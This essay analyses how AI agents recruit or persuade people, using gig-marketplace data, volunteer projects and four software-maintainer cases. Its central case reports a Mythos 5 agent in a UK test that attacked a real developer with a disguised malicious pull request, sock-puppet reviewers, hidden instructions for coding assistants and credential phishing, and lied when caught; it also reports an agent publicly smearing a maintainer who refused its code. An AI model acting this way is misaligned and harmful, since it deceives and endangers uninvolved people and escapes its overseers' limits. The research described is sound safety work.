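The best-known case of an AI hiring somebody dates from 2023, and people did much of the work. OpenAI described it in GPT-4's system card, a document about the model's risks. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, was testing whether the model could get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with poor eyesight, and he helped. GPT-4 could not use a web browser, so a researcher operated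 the site for it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reviewed the published record and pointed out that the researcher had also suggested TaskRabbit.

Some marketplaces now have a programming interface, which lets software send commands directly without a person clicking through the site. RentAHuman is the most prominent. According to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched it in early February 2026 as a site where AI agents hire people for physical work.

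### How a hire works

The agent first posts a task with a description, a price and the number of workers it will hire. This takes seconds if somebody has already set up an account with a means of payment. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that an AI agent is not a legal person, so the contract has to belong to its developer, the account owner or the platform.

After posting a task, the agent has to wait for applications. Somebody must be awake, notice the task and decide that the pay is worth the work. The agent can instead search workers' profiles by skill, location and hourly rate and offer one of them the job, but then it has to wait for that person's answer.

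An agent can choose among the applicants almost instantly, unless it wants to interview them. The worker then travels to the place, does the job and sends proof, such as a photograph. For physical work this is likely to be the longest wait, and the agent can't speed up the worker's journey. If the worker doesn't turn up, the agent has to choose another applicant and wait again.

RentAHuman holds the buyer's money in escrow until the task is complete, and *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* (Becher, 2026) likewise describes workers being paid once the job is done. Late payment therefore usually doesn't delay the plan, since the agent already has what it needs. It matters if the plan needs the same worker again, because someone still waiting for last week's $25 may not accept another job.

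### RentAHuman's first two weeks

The fullest evidence about this kind of hiring comes from *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026). The two independent researchers downloaded all 303 tasks publicly visible on RentAHuman on 20 February 2026, the oldest of which dated from 5 February. Programmatic channels accounted for 99 of the tasks (32.7%), with 52 coming through the site's programming interface and 47 through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. The other 204 came through the ordinary website.

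A programmatic post does not prove that an AI acted alone. The researchers found one account that had posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds, much faster than anyone could type them, but a person could write 20 adverts in advance and have a script post them. Mehta and Deshkumar accept that they cannot rule out a human operator behind the MCP accounts. They also call 32.7% a lower bound, because software can post through a web browser and look like a person. That bound applies only to automated posting, and the share of tasks that an AI thought of for itself could be far smaller.

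The site's labels did not help workers identify tasks that had been posted programmatically. The site labelled the poster as "human" on 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 programmatic ones.

Many people were looking for work. The median task drew 29 applications and the most popular drew 7,815, although the median pay was only $25 per worker and more than a third of tasks paid under $10. The 303 tasks offered 12,049 places in total, since one advert for social media followers might have 500. RentAHuman reported 539,000 registered workers, or about 45 for every place.

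Evidence of finished work is much scarcer.

| Status on 20 February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Open | 168 |
| Cancelled | 50 |
| Assigned | 39 |
| Completed | 37 |
| Partly filled | 9 |

Of the 303 tasks, 37 are marked as completed, but only two of those show that somebody got the job. A requester can close a task by hand whether or not anybody did it, so the "completed" label may mean only that the requester lost interest.

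The paper also says that 295 of the 303 tasks (97.4%) were filled or partly filled, but the number can't be higher than 85, because 168 tasks were still open and 50 had been cancelled. The next sentence in the paper attributes 194 of the 295 "fills" to only nine tasks, so 295 must be the number of places filled, out of 12,049, or 2.4%. A later table gives a fill rate of 0.8%, or about 96 places, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. It also gives two totals for applications, 50,953 in the text and 29,953 in the table. Even the lower total, divided by the higher number of filled places, gives about a hundred applications per filled place.

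Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some requesters were getting work without paying for it. One of the researchers applied for a task that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid. This was a single trial, and the researchers allow that a new marketplace may simply have few completed deals. Some of the adverts were probably not jobs. Futurism reported that, within a week of the launch, people looking for remote work had overrun the task board with adverts for themselves. Each of these would count as an unfilled task while it stayed up.

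We can therefore infer little from the low completion rate about how workers would treat an agent that promptly chose an applicant and paid. A typical task drew 29 applicants, so such an agent would probably have someone to choose from. But applying takes a few minutes and commits a worker to very little, so an application is weak evidence that the worker would do a task such as carrying a parcel across town.

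The study recorded how many people applied for each task, but not how soon. The posting dates give a rough limit on the speed of the market. Since 57.1% of the tasks went up by 9 February, only about 130 were posted later. Even if all of those were still open on 20 February, at least 38 of the 168 open tasks had been listed for more than ten days, about seven times the length of AISI's 34.5-hour run. Some of them may have stayed open because they had hundreds of places to fill or offered no real job.

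Physical work is the main reason for an agent to use such a site, but it made up a small part of the tasks posted. Mehta and Deshkumar found 14 tasks that required the worker to be in a particular place. They give this as 8.3%, which is correct for the 168 open tasks but not for all 303. In one case, whose outcome they do not report, an MCP account named "Clawdia" posted a request for someone to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 that day and bring him a cold drink.

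They also found openly dubious tasks, including account fraud and impersonation. One poster wanted someone to pose as another person in job interviews, and a related advert from the same source drew 72 applications. A marketplace could refuse to publish such adverts, but the researchers saw no sign that this one did. They tested seven simple screening rules on the 303 tasks, which flagged 52, only one of them wrongly. A careful poster could still get past rules like these, and many tasks look innocent by themselves. In one set of seven, for example, an automated system paid people to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours.

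### Two days as a worker

In February 2026, WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered himself for hire on the site. He asked for $20 an hour, well under the default rate of $50, and received no messages on the first afternoon, according to Futurism. He cut his rate to $5, but still no agent contacted him, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. So he began applying for tasks himself. He got no answer to his first application, for a task that paid $10 to listen to a podcast and post about it.

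An agent called Adi then offered Rogers $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of an AI start-up. When he hesitated, the agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him, which put him off. He took a third job, but after two days he had still earned nothing.

One reporter's two days are a small sample, but the flower delivery is informative because it had a persistent requester and a good price, which most of the 303 tasks seem to have lacked. A day later, Adi still had no delivery. Reminders take an agent almost no effort to send, so it can easily send too many, and here they gave an undecided man a reason to say no.

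### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, hired people for longer. SFist (2026) reported in April that the company had told an agent called Luna to open a shop in San Francisco for less than $100,000 and make a profit. According to Good Morning America, Luna advertised on Indeed and other job sites, invited 20 candidates to phone interviews and made offers to a handful of them. Two people took jobs, and a founder said some offers came after about three minutes on the phone.

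Those three minutes were the agent's part of the process. The candidates still had to see the advert, apply, find time for a call and become free to start, and a faster decision would not have made any of that happen sooner. Luna then lost some of what it had gained, because it failed to schedule any staff for opening day. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), system errors also led it to try to hire someone in Afghanistan.

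Andon Labs gave Luna a lot of help. The founders signed a three-year lease, and the company's team did the shop work until Luna hired people. Staff approve significant purchases, according to Moneywise. Fortune (2026) reports that the two workers are formally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in Luna's name, describes the agent taking problems such as broken tools and missing capabilities to "the Board".

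This help came where outsiders would otherwise have had reason to refuse, since a landlord wants a tenant it can sue and a worker wants an employer who will pay. Felix Johnson, one of the two people Luna hired, was wary because he knew about AI scams. An agent with no company behind it would have had a harder time reassuring him.

Andon Labs has repeated the experiment with a café in Stockholm, this time backing another agent, Mona. Mona applied for permits, advertised on Indeed and LinkedIn, and hired baristas after phone interviews (Euronews, 2026).

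### Volunteers for the AI Village

The AI Village provides better dates. It is a group of agents, run by AI Digest, that share a chat room and work on long projects, each with its own computer. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* gives their hours as 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. Pacific time on weekdays, up from fewer hours in the past. The agents keep memories from one day to the next, so a project can last longer than a single run. Everyone who helps them can know that they are AIs.

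AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025) reports that the agents took on the goal in its title on 15 May 2025. Twenty-three people came to the celebration on 18 June, 34 days later. The agents were running for two hours each weekday at the time, so they had worked for only about 50 hours by then.

The agents caused much of the delay themselves. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that three of them sent eight emails to venues between them in 26 days. One agent made up a budget and a mailing list of 93 people. The group spent four days trying to find the list, even after several humans had told them that it did not exist. The organisers eventually told the agents to forget about venues and pick a park, and provided someone to stream the event online.

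People responded much faster. The agents needed a host to read the story aloud. One agent emailed two people on the guest list, and both said yes. Another agent had already posted a request on Twitter. Larissa Schiavo saw it on 17 June, the day before the event, and offered to help.

Schiavo writes in *PRIMARY HOPE* that an agent answered her offer in 15 minutes. She confirmed at 1:25 p.m. and wrote twice more that afternoon to ask for instructions, not realizing that the agents had gone offline. They returned at 6 p.m. on the day of the event and sent her the slides at 6:08, less than an hour before she was due to read from them. She was in the park by 6:30, about 29 hours after she had confirmed, and had spent nearly all of that time waiting for the agents.

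Schiavo was more willing to help than most strangers would be. She was working with Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems might be conscious, and she wanted to see what would happen. She thought many people would ignore the request as spam. Most of the audience were people she knew.

The agents had less success when they needed more people. In September 2025 they tried to run a psychology experiment and recruited 39 participants over two weeks, according to AI Digest's *Research Robots*. AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment* puts the number they needed at 126 and attributes the shortfall partly to CAPTCHAs and platform errors.

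In February 2026 the agents' goal was to get a park cleaned. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*, a summary written by an AI model, says that their formal requests for human helpers got no replies, but that they did better with articles and social media. The agents started on Monday 9 February and had 13 sign-ups by Friday, ten for a park in the Bronx and three for one in San Francisco. On Thursday, a volunteer who had found the project online cleaned a park in Philadelphia without being asked. The organisers' message in AI Digest's *Pick your own goal (agents bid 3.7 Sonnet farewell)* (2026) confirms that clean-ups took place that weekend, five or six days after the agents started.

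San Francisco's parks department wanted three to four weeks' notice, so the agents postponed the event there and concentrated on the Bronx, where they could go ahead sooner. They could switch because the goal was to clean a park, and almost any park would do. If they had needed the San Francisco park, the five days would have become about a month.

The agents organised another event in June 2026, with much more help. According to AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026), the agents received a week of Schiavo's time and $1,000 for her to spend. On the first day, 8 June, she offered them two venues and signed the rental agreement. A year earlier, the agents had searched for weeks without getting a venue. The event took place on 13 June without one of the agents that had prepared it, because Anthropic had suspended access to that model under a US export control directive.

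More than 70 people said they would come, and 15 did. Paid workers would probably be more reliable, since guests at a free event lose nothing by staying home. Even so, an agent that counted on everyone who said yes would have expected nearly five times as many people as came.

### Strangers hired for sabotage

All of this work was harmless or nearly so. The closest comparison for seriously harmful work involves human recruiters. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European governments have accused its intelligence services of using messaging apps to recruit strangers for paid sabotage. In March 2024, for example, a group of men set fire to a warehouse in east London that held supplies for Ukraine. Dylan Earl, who organised the attack, had been in touch over Telegram with an account linked to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force. Police arrested him the following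 month, and in October 2025 a judge sentenced him to 17 years in prison.

Seth Jones's report *Russia's Shadow War Against the West* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2025) counts three Russian attacks in Europe in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. These are Russian attacks in general, so only some will have begun with a job offer to a stranger.

Such counts show that some people will do serious damage for someone they have never met. They can't be used to work out how often recruitment attempts succeed, because they include an attack only after somebody connects it to Russia. They leave out people who ignore the message or who take an advance and do nothing. They also miss some attacks and plots, because investigators may blame a fire on bad wiring and police may not disclose a plot they have stopped.

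Suppose recruiters approach 200 people and ten of them start fires. Investigators trace only six of the fires to the recruiters, and police announce that they stopped two other plots. The public record then contains eight cases, six of which succeeded, so the success rate appears to be 75%. The true rate is ten in 200, or 5%. Arrest counts would also be skewed, since the police are more likely to catch careless recruits than careful ones.

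## Trying to win a software maintainer's approval: four cases

Of the plans that need someone's consent, those that depend on a software maintainer are the best documented. They leave much better records than attempts to recruit saboteurs. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program, which the program's maintainer can accept (merge) or refuse. Maintainers handle most pull requests in public on sites such as GitHub, which keep dated records of the request, the discussion and the answer.

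A pull request that nobody answers stays out of the program, so ignoring it protects the project as well as refusing it does. An agent trying to get its code merged quickly has to persuade someone to act.

AI software wrote the requests in three of the cases below, and people ran the fourth. Two attempts ended in refusal and two in approval.

### A day and a half in July

In AISI's test, agents had to break into a simulated network named "Doing Life" and find a hidden piece of information. One agent, built on Mythos 5, found no way in and began searching the public internet for words from the fictional setting. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* explains that one developer's GitHub project happened to have such a word in its name. Activity around that project led the agent to a second developer, whose public email address shared a term with the simulated network's records. Neither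 developer was connected to the test.

The agent concluded from these coincidences that the network it was attacking would install the developers' software. If it could get malicious code into that software, an automatic update would carry the code into the network. As Gooding describes it, the plan depended on one person, the maintainer, who had to approve and merge the change and then release a new version.

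The alert that exposed the agent came on the morning of Tuesday 28 July. If the run was still going then, as seems likely, it had begun on Sunday evening or early on Monday, British time. The agent would have had two nights and one working day to win a maintainer's approval.

The agent used the name miraholt31 to send a pull request to myNetwork, a program for scanning networks. The change looked like an ordinary bug fix but hid malicious code. The agent also contacted the developers directly under invented names. Gooding counts five file transfers. Two carried malicious code, and three urged the maintainer to merge and release the change. AISI could not establish whether anyone opened any of the files. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*, the agent switched to Danish for a maintainer who spoke it.

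Some of the agent's efforts would have bypassed the maintainer's decision. It planted hidden instructions for the AI coding assistants that developers use. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) adds that it sent some of its emails to steal the credentials it would need to merge the change itself.

The first known human reaction came from somebody the agent had not contacted. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, had applied unsuccessfully for more than 20 internships over the summer. Reuters reports that he was looking for GitHub projects he could help with to improve his portfolio. SC Media reports that he found the pull request first and then the hidden instructions in another of the developer's projects, but Gooding writes that he found the instructions first.

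According to Gooding, Demir ran the suspicious code in a container, a sealed-off environment for testing, before he warned anyone. This briefly gave the agent control inside the container, but it found nothing to take. Demir then posted on the project's page that the pull request contained "a hidden malware dropper", a program that installs harmful software.

The agent replied as miraholt31 that the change was harmless. It also replaced the malicious code with a new version and claimed to have corrected an accidental mistake, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Then a second account, supposedly belonging to Lena Brandt, an engineer in Germany, claimed to have reviewed the code and found it clean. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report in which the first account thanks the second for "the independent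 verification".

Demir now seemed to be facing two people, who had both argued in detail that he was wrong. He told Reuters that their replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He reviewed the code with Claude, a chatbot made by the same company as the model behind the agent, and stood by his warning. He still thought his opponent was human, "because it was clearly lying to me". The maintainer eventually agreed with him and rejected the change "for security reasons".

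Demir's public warning came within 34.5 hours of the pull request's opening, according to the diagram in the technical report. The refusal came later, at a time the diagram does not show.

The run ended after AISI's security monitoring separately detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, an anonymity network. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Demir's warning had protected the project but had not reached the people responsible for the agent. He learned that he had been arguing with software only when AISI contacted him later.

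### How near it came to working

AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow, because it depended on people being vigilant. In this case, the maintainer had a detailed warning from a stranger. Reuters could not reach the maintainer, so it is unclear whether they would have noticed the malicious code without the warning. Demir was there by chance, and he nearly gave up the argument because he doubted himself.

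However, the maintainer's approval would not have made the agent's plan succeed. The simulated network was not connected to myNetwork, so a new release would not have brought the agent any closer to the hidden information. According to Chaos Labs, earlier versions of the malicious code could still have harmed real users who installed the program if the maintainer had approved them. The final version depended on an address inside AISI's test network and would not have worked anywhere else.

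Several features of the test made an attempt more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, so this one did not have to escape from anything. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous activity. SC Media reports that a configuration error gave some agents the prompt for an easier version of the network, and in the two most serious Mythos 5 runs the prompt wrongly ruled out the intended way in. The prompts did not forbid agents to deceive people. Willison thought it "entirely unsurprising" that agents set up like this attacked real targets.

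The faulty prompts do not fully explain the behaviour, since AISI also saw it in some runs with the right instructions. The unsanctioned actions occurred in only ten of the 122 runs. Nine of those were by Mythos 5, which went outside the test in about one in five of its 43 runs.

These conditions affected how likely the agent was to try, but not how Demir or the maintainer responded. Neither knew about the test, and both treated the agent as they would any stranger on the internet. The case is therefore better evidence about people than a simulation in which a second model plays the victim.

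### What the agent believed about the maintainer

In August, AISI could not say whether the agent knew it was deceiving real people. According to iTnews, the agent reasoned at one point that "we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real". But it continued to treat the developers as part of the exercise.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's follow-up study, tested whether a mistaken belief that real people were simulated could account for the attack. An agent on a long job periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious change and replaced the wording that called real people simulated. They also added as many as 16 clarifications indicating in various ways that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the test.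 The agent then carried on from the edited summary, while a simulator with no internet access played the outside world.

With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack, or at least prepared to, in all 25 trials. But when the researchers stopped and asked it about the situation, about four clarifications were enough for it to say, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm real people. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 trials.

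When the researchers asked the agent whether the maintainer was real, it often gave poor reasons for saying no. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. In about a third of its answers, it argued that a fair exercise needs a reliable way in and that nobody would design one that depended on a real stranger running an attacker's code, so the stranger must be part of the exercise. The researchers call this circular because it assumes that the exercise was meant to go through the maintainer. The agent was right that strangers are unreliable, but it could have concluded that its plan was bad rather than that the maintainer was fake.

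Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model favours conclusions that let it continue its task. As the simulated attacks went on, Mythos 5 said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had learned in the meantime and judged that in 18 of 25 trials the evidence suggested the maintainer was real.

This explanation calls for caution because it relies on the model's written reasoning, which may not show what caused its behaviour, and because the trials were simulated. The results also depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked about harm to a real person, six of seven models often attacked after saying that they would cause such harm. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they answered and what they did.

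If the explanation is right, an agent like this won't reliably stop when it learns that it is dealing with a real person. Its plan would then be more likely to end because the person refuses than because the agent reconsiders.

The researchers also ran 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how common such attacks were. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved outsider in 60% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while none of the other six models did so in more than 8%. Astra usually wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated, which makes its figure hard to interpret. Newer Anthropic models hardly ever attacked, but they were much more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their alignment.

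The outsiders in these challenges were also simulated, so the percentages show how often agents tried, not how often real people would have agreed. When Mythos 5 gave up, it did so mainly because of practical obstacles. In one example, it couldn't get an email address or a GitHub account, so it never reached a maintainer who might have refused.

AISI also arranged for METR to review the incident independently, and the follow-up study says AISI was sharing the transcripts with METR for that review. AISI's list of posts, which runs to 26 October 2026, does not include a review, though METR may publish it elsewhere. For now, the detailed analyses of the incident come from AISI, which ran the test, and Anthropic, which made the model.

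### Fedora: a maintainer gives way

In May 2026, in a case involving the Linux system Fedora, long machine-written replies defending an incorrect fix reportedly did wear down a maintainer, who eventually merged it.

An agent can write a thousand-word reply in well under a minute, but a maintainer needs four or five minutes to read it and much longer to check it against the code. After ten such replies, the maintainer has spent most of an hour on reading alone, usually without pay, and merging the change is one way to make the messages stop.

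Demir also faced long explanations, which made him doubt himself. But he could settle the claim he was defending by running the code. It can be much harder to show that a plausible fix is wrong, particularly if the fault appears only on some machines.

It is unclear who was behind the Fedora replies. The account's owner said that someone had compromised his credentials. If so, an intruder was using his name, perhaps with an agent writing the replies; otherwise, the agent may have been the owner's. Either way, a person may have chosen the target and told the agent to keep arguing, so the episode is weak evidence of what an agent would do on its own initiative. It is better evidence about the maintainer, who had to deal with the same replies whoever had ordered them.

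Even so, approving a wrong fix is much less serious than approving a backdoor. Maintainers merge mistakes quite often and undo them when somebody complains. A maintainer who is too tired to argue about a bug might still react sharply to a suggestion that the code is malicious, as myNetwork's maintainer did.

### matplotlib: a refusal and a public attack

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python tool for drawing charts. In February 2026 an AI agent opened a pull request with a small change meant to make matplotlib run faster. Shambaugh closed it the same day. The maintainers had set that task aside for human newcomers, and they wanted a person to take responsibility for any AI-written code.

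By the next day the agent had published a blog post accusing him of prejudice against AI and of protecting his own position, citing his past contributions as evidence. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) says only that an agent "allegedly" wrote the attack. An anonymous person who later claimed to be the agent's operator said they had not told it to go after Shambaugh.

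The attack did not change his answer, and the agent soon published an apology. Shambaugh wrote his own account, which was widely read. By attacking him, the agent had turned a routine refusal of a minor change into a public warning about itself. Shambaugh still thought a similar attack might work against someone else. He had little to fear from people looking into his past, but that isn't true of everyone.

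Meanwhile the agent seems to have been dealing with several other projects. According to *Morning Later* (crabby-rathbun, 2026), a 12 February log probably written by the same agent, the agent was checking its pull requests every 30 minutes. A maintainer of PySCF, a chemistry program, had suggested blocking the account behind one of them, warning that it was an AI running on OpenClaw, software that lets a model act through its owner's computer and accounts.

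If any project would serve an agent's purpose, one refusal does little harm, but maintainers can see what an account has done elsewhere, so a bad reputation may follow it from one project to the next. According to the log, the PySCF warning was about the nature of the account and did not mention any problem with the code.

The log also shows the agent waiting for its own operator. Its list of next steps included a decision it needed from the operator about the PySCF warning, including whether to try again from a different account. An agent that asks permission has to wait for one more person, who may be asleep or may say no. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 had nobody to ask and created its second account without waiting.

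### xz: two years of useful work

The people who put a backdoor into xz, a set of compression tools used in most versions of Linux, took far longer and got much further. Lasse Collin maintained the project alone and unpaid. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent him a small, harmless change, and over the following months sent more, many of them useful.

In spring 2022, other people began to complain on the project's mailing list that changes were taking too long and that xz needed a new maintainer. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. By the end of June he was describing Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer. The complainers left almost no trace elsewhere, and many who have studied the case believe they belonged to the same operation as Jia Tan, although nobody has proved it.

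By the end of December 2022, about 14 months after the first contribution, Jia Tan could merge changes without asking for approval. In the AISI case, Mythos 5 observed that the maintainer it was targeting merged their own changes within about a minute, and someone with Jia Tan's access could merge theirs just as fast.

Jia Tan waited more than another year before using that access to do harm. The backdoor went out in a new release of xz on 24 February 2024, some 28 months after the first contribution. That is nearly 600 times as long as AISI's 34.5-hour run. Jia Tan also needed the cooperation of the people who assemble versions of Linux, because they decide which release of xz their users get. Jia Tan pressed several of them to adopt the new release, and test versions of Debian and Fedora included it.

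Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, announced the backdoor on 29 March 2024, five weeks after its release. He was testing a database, not reviewing xz, when he noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should, and he kept looking until he found out why. Most ordinary users had not yet received the backdoored version.

An agent might do some of this faster, writing years' worth of small contributions in a few days and cultivating many maintainers at once. The security researcher Piergiorgio Ladisa told Reuters that autonomous agents could "dramatically increase the scale" of attempts to trick maintainers. But Collin came to rely on Jia Tan by seeing the same person turn up with useful work month after month, and an agent could not shorten that time by writing faster. A newcomer who sent a hundred good changes in a week would also attract a lot of curiosity.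 An agent that took the slow route would have to pass its work from one run to the next many times.

The xz attacker and AISI's agent both used what appear to be invented supporters, with opposite results. The supporters on the xz mailing list complained that Collin was slow. He was slow and felt bad about it, and they proposed giving a helpful person more to do. "Lena Brandt" had to deny that a particular piece of code was malicious, which Demir could test himself. Invented supporters seem more dangerous when they play on a tired person's sense of duty than when they dispute a fact that somebody can check. The Fedora case also fits this, as far as anyone can tell, because the maintainer seems to have run out of patience before settling the technical question.

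### The cases side by side

| Case | Elapsed time | People approached | Answer | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Less than 34.5 hours from request to public warning | Two developers | Refusal | A student looking for projects to help with; separately, AISI's network monitoring |
| Fedora, May 2026 | Uncertain | At least one maintainer | Approval of a wrong fix | Uncertain |
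| matplotlib, February 2026 | Refusal the same day; public attack by the next | One maintainer, plus others at other projects | Refusal | The maintainer |
| xz, 2021 to 2024 | About 14 months to gain access, 28 to release the backdoor and one more until discovery | One maintainer, then several people who assemble versions of Linux | Approval | An engineer investigating slow logins |

The matplotlib refusal took less than a day, while the only approval with a clear timetable took more than a year. This may be because a maintainer can refuse in a few seconds with one good objection, but needs much longer to trust a stranger with the whole project. However, maintainers merge small changes from strangers within hours, and these merges rarely get written about. The comparison therefore suggests that important requests take longer to approve than to refuse, but it is weak evidence about unimportant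 ones.

In both the AISI and xz cases, someone the attacker had not approached noticed the malicious code. Anyone who can see a request or its effects might therefore expose the plan, and in open-source software that includes anyone with an internet connection. This visibility improves security, but most other gates lack it. Outsiders can't see a strange payment request sent to a bank clerk, for example, so they can't object to it.

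### Why four cases cannot give a rate

As with the sabotage counts, the public record leaves out most attempts. Maintainers close poor machine-written pull requests every day, and hardly anyone hears about them. The record also omits malicious changes that nobody has found, and the xz backdoor might still be one of them if Freund had ignored a half-second delay. Leaving out the refusals makes maintainers look easier to fool than they are, while leaving out the undiscovered changes has the opposite effect. The four cases can't show how far these errors cancel out.

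Calculating a rate would require a count of all the requests that agents make, and that count is not available. The open-source developer James Garbutt (2026) compared the number of pull requests across various projects. All of the projects were on course to receive more in 2026, some nearly three times as many, while the number of problem reports was flat or falling in most of them. He thinks this is what one would expect if agents send code before discussing anything, but he says there is no reliable way to know which contributions came from agents working without a person.

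It is hard to say how this growth affects maintainers' review. A maintainer with too many requests may leave more of them unanswered, which keeps out good changes as well as bad ones, or may merge them after a quick glance. Axios reported in March that most of the increase was reaching the most popular projects, which have more people to handle it. James Ranson, who maintains a smaller project, told Axios that he and others were "all just praying" not to be next. When Jia Tan arrived, xz had an enormous number of users but only one maintainer, who was tired.

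The four requests also differed too much to pool. The matplotlib change was harmless, the Fedora one was mistaken, and in the xz case people spent years reaching a position where they no longer had to ask. Only AISI's agent asked a real maintainer to accept malicious code within a single run. The one refusal it received is weak evidence, because even if maintainers approved half of all such requests, the first would have an even chance of being refused.

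## How likely a person is to refuse

In AISI's test, one maintainer's refusal was enough to keep the agent's code out of myNetwork. When another person could help just as well, a refusal wastes only one request and the time the agent spent waiting for an answer.

Let *a* be the share of people the agent asks who accept, counting those who never answer as not accepting. If 20 in every 100 people accept, the agent makes an average of five approaches for each helper. In general, one helper takes an average of 1/*a* approaches and *k* helpers take *k*/*a*, so at *a* = 0.2 a plan that needs five helpers takes an average of 25 approaches.

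An agent with a deadline can't rely on the average, because it may be unlucky. At *a* = 0.2, there is about an 11% chance that none of the ten people it approaches will accept. The last column of the table gives the number of approaches an agent would need for a 95% chance of finding five helpers.

| Share who accept | Average approaches for one helper | Average for five | Approaches for a 95% chance of five |
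|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| 20% | 5 | 25 | 44 |
| 5% | 20 | 100 | 181 |
| 1% | 100 | 500 | About 910 |

The time this takes depends on whether the agent asks people one at a time. At *a* = 0.2, the agent fails an average of four times before someone accepts. If all four people stay silent and the agent waits two days for each, it sends the successful request after eight days, more than five times the length of AISI's 34.5-hour run. Writing to 44 people at once avoids nearly all of that wait but reveals the request to all of them.

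The rule assumes that each answer is independent of the last. This holds even if some people are more willing than others, provided that the agent approaches them in random order, but it fails if people are less likely to accept some requests than others. Suppose that for half of all requests, 35% of people would accept, and for the other half, only 5% would. The average acceptance rate is still 20%, but finding one helper now takes an average of (1/0.35 + 1/0.05)/2, or about 11, approaches instead of five. After six refusals in a row, the agent has probably made the unpopular kind of request, and its seventh approach will probably fail too.

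If nobody can replace a gatekeeper, the AI has only one chance to ask, so *a* is the probability of getting past that step. AISI's test produced only one answer to a request of this kind, so any estimate of *a* has to come from other situations.

### People who can see that the request is wrong

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s are the best-known attempt to measure how many people will do something they can see is wrong. *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* describes the basic version. Members of the public, mostly men, volunteered for what they thought was a study of memory. An experimenter told each volunteer to act as a teacher and give another man, the learner, an electric shock whenever he failed to recall a word. The shocks rose from 15 volts to 450 in steps of 15. The volunteers did not know that the learner was working with Milgram and that the shocks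 were fake. All of them went to at least 300 volts, and 65% went to 450.

Ethical concerns later made it hard to repeat the full procedure, so Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, repeated only part of it. The learner first protests at 150 volts, and 79% of Milgram's volunteers who went past that point had continued to the end. Burger therefore took 70 adults only as far as 150 volts. According to The Psychologist, 70% were willing to go on, compared with 82.5% in the 1960s. If 79% of those people had continued to the end, about 55% of Burger's participants would have reached 450 volts, compared with 65% of Milgram's. With only 70 people, chance could account for much of the difference between the two studies.

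More recent obedience rates are no lower. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, report that 36 of 40 participants in the standard role pressed all ten switches, up to 150 volts. Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram's Experiment Today?* notes that an earlier replication by Dolinski and colleagues used weaker shocks than Milgram's, which makes its high obedience rate less surprising. The same caution applies to the 2025 study.

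The well-known 65% obedience rate comes from one of the 23 versions of the experiment that Milgram ran. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) pooled the 21 versions in which full obedience meant going to the maximum voltage, and found that 43.6% of the 740 participants did so. At that rate, an AI that needed five helpers would have to approach between 11 and 12 people on average. But the 43.6% depends on which situations Milgram chose to test.

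*Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique published in July 2026, uses archival research to argue that Milgram adjusted his procedure until it produced high rates of obedience, and that later writers read too much into the results. It accepts that situations influence people. If the critique is right, the 65% obedience rate is closer to what an organiser can get after many adjustments than to what an ordinary request gets.

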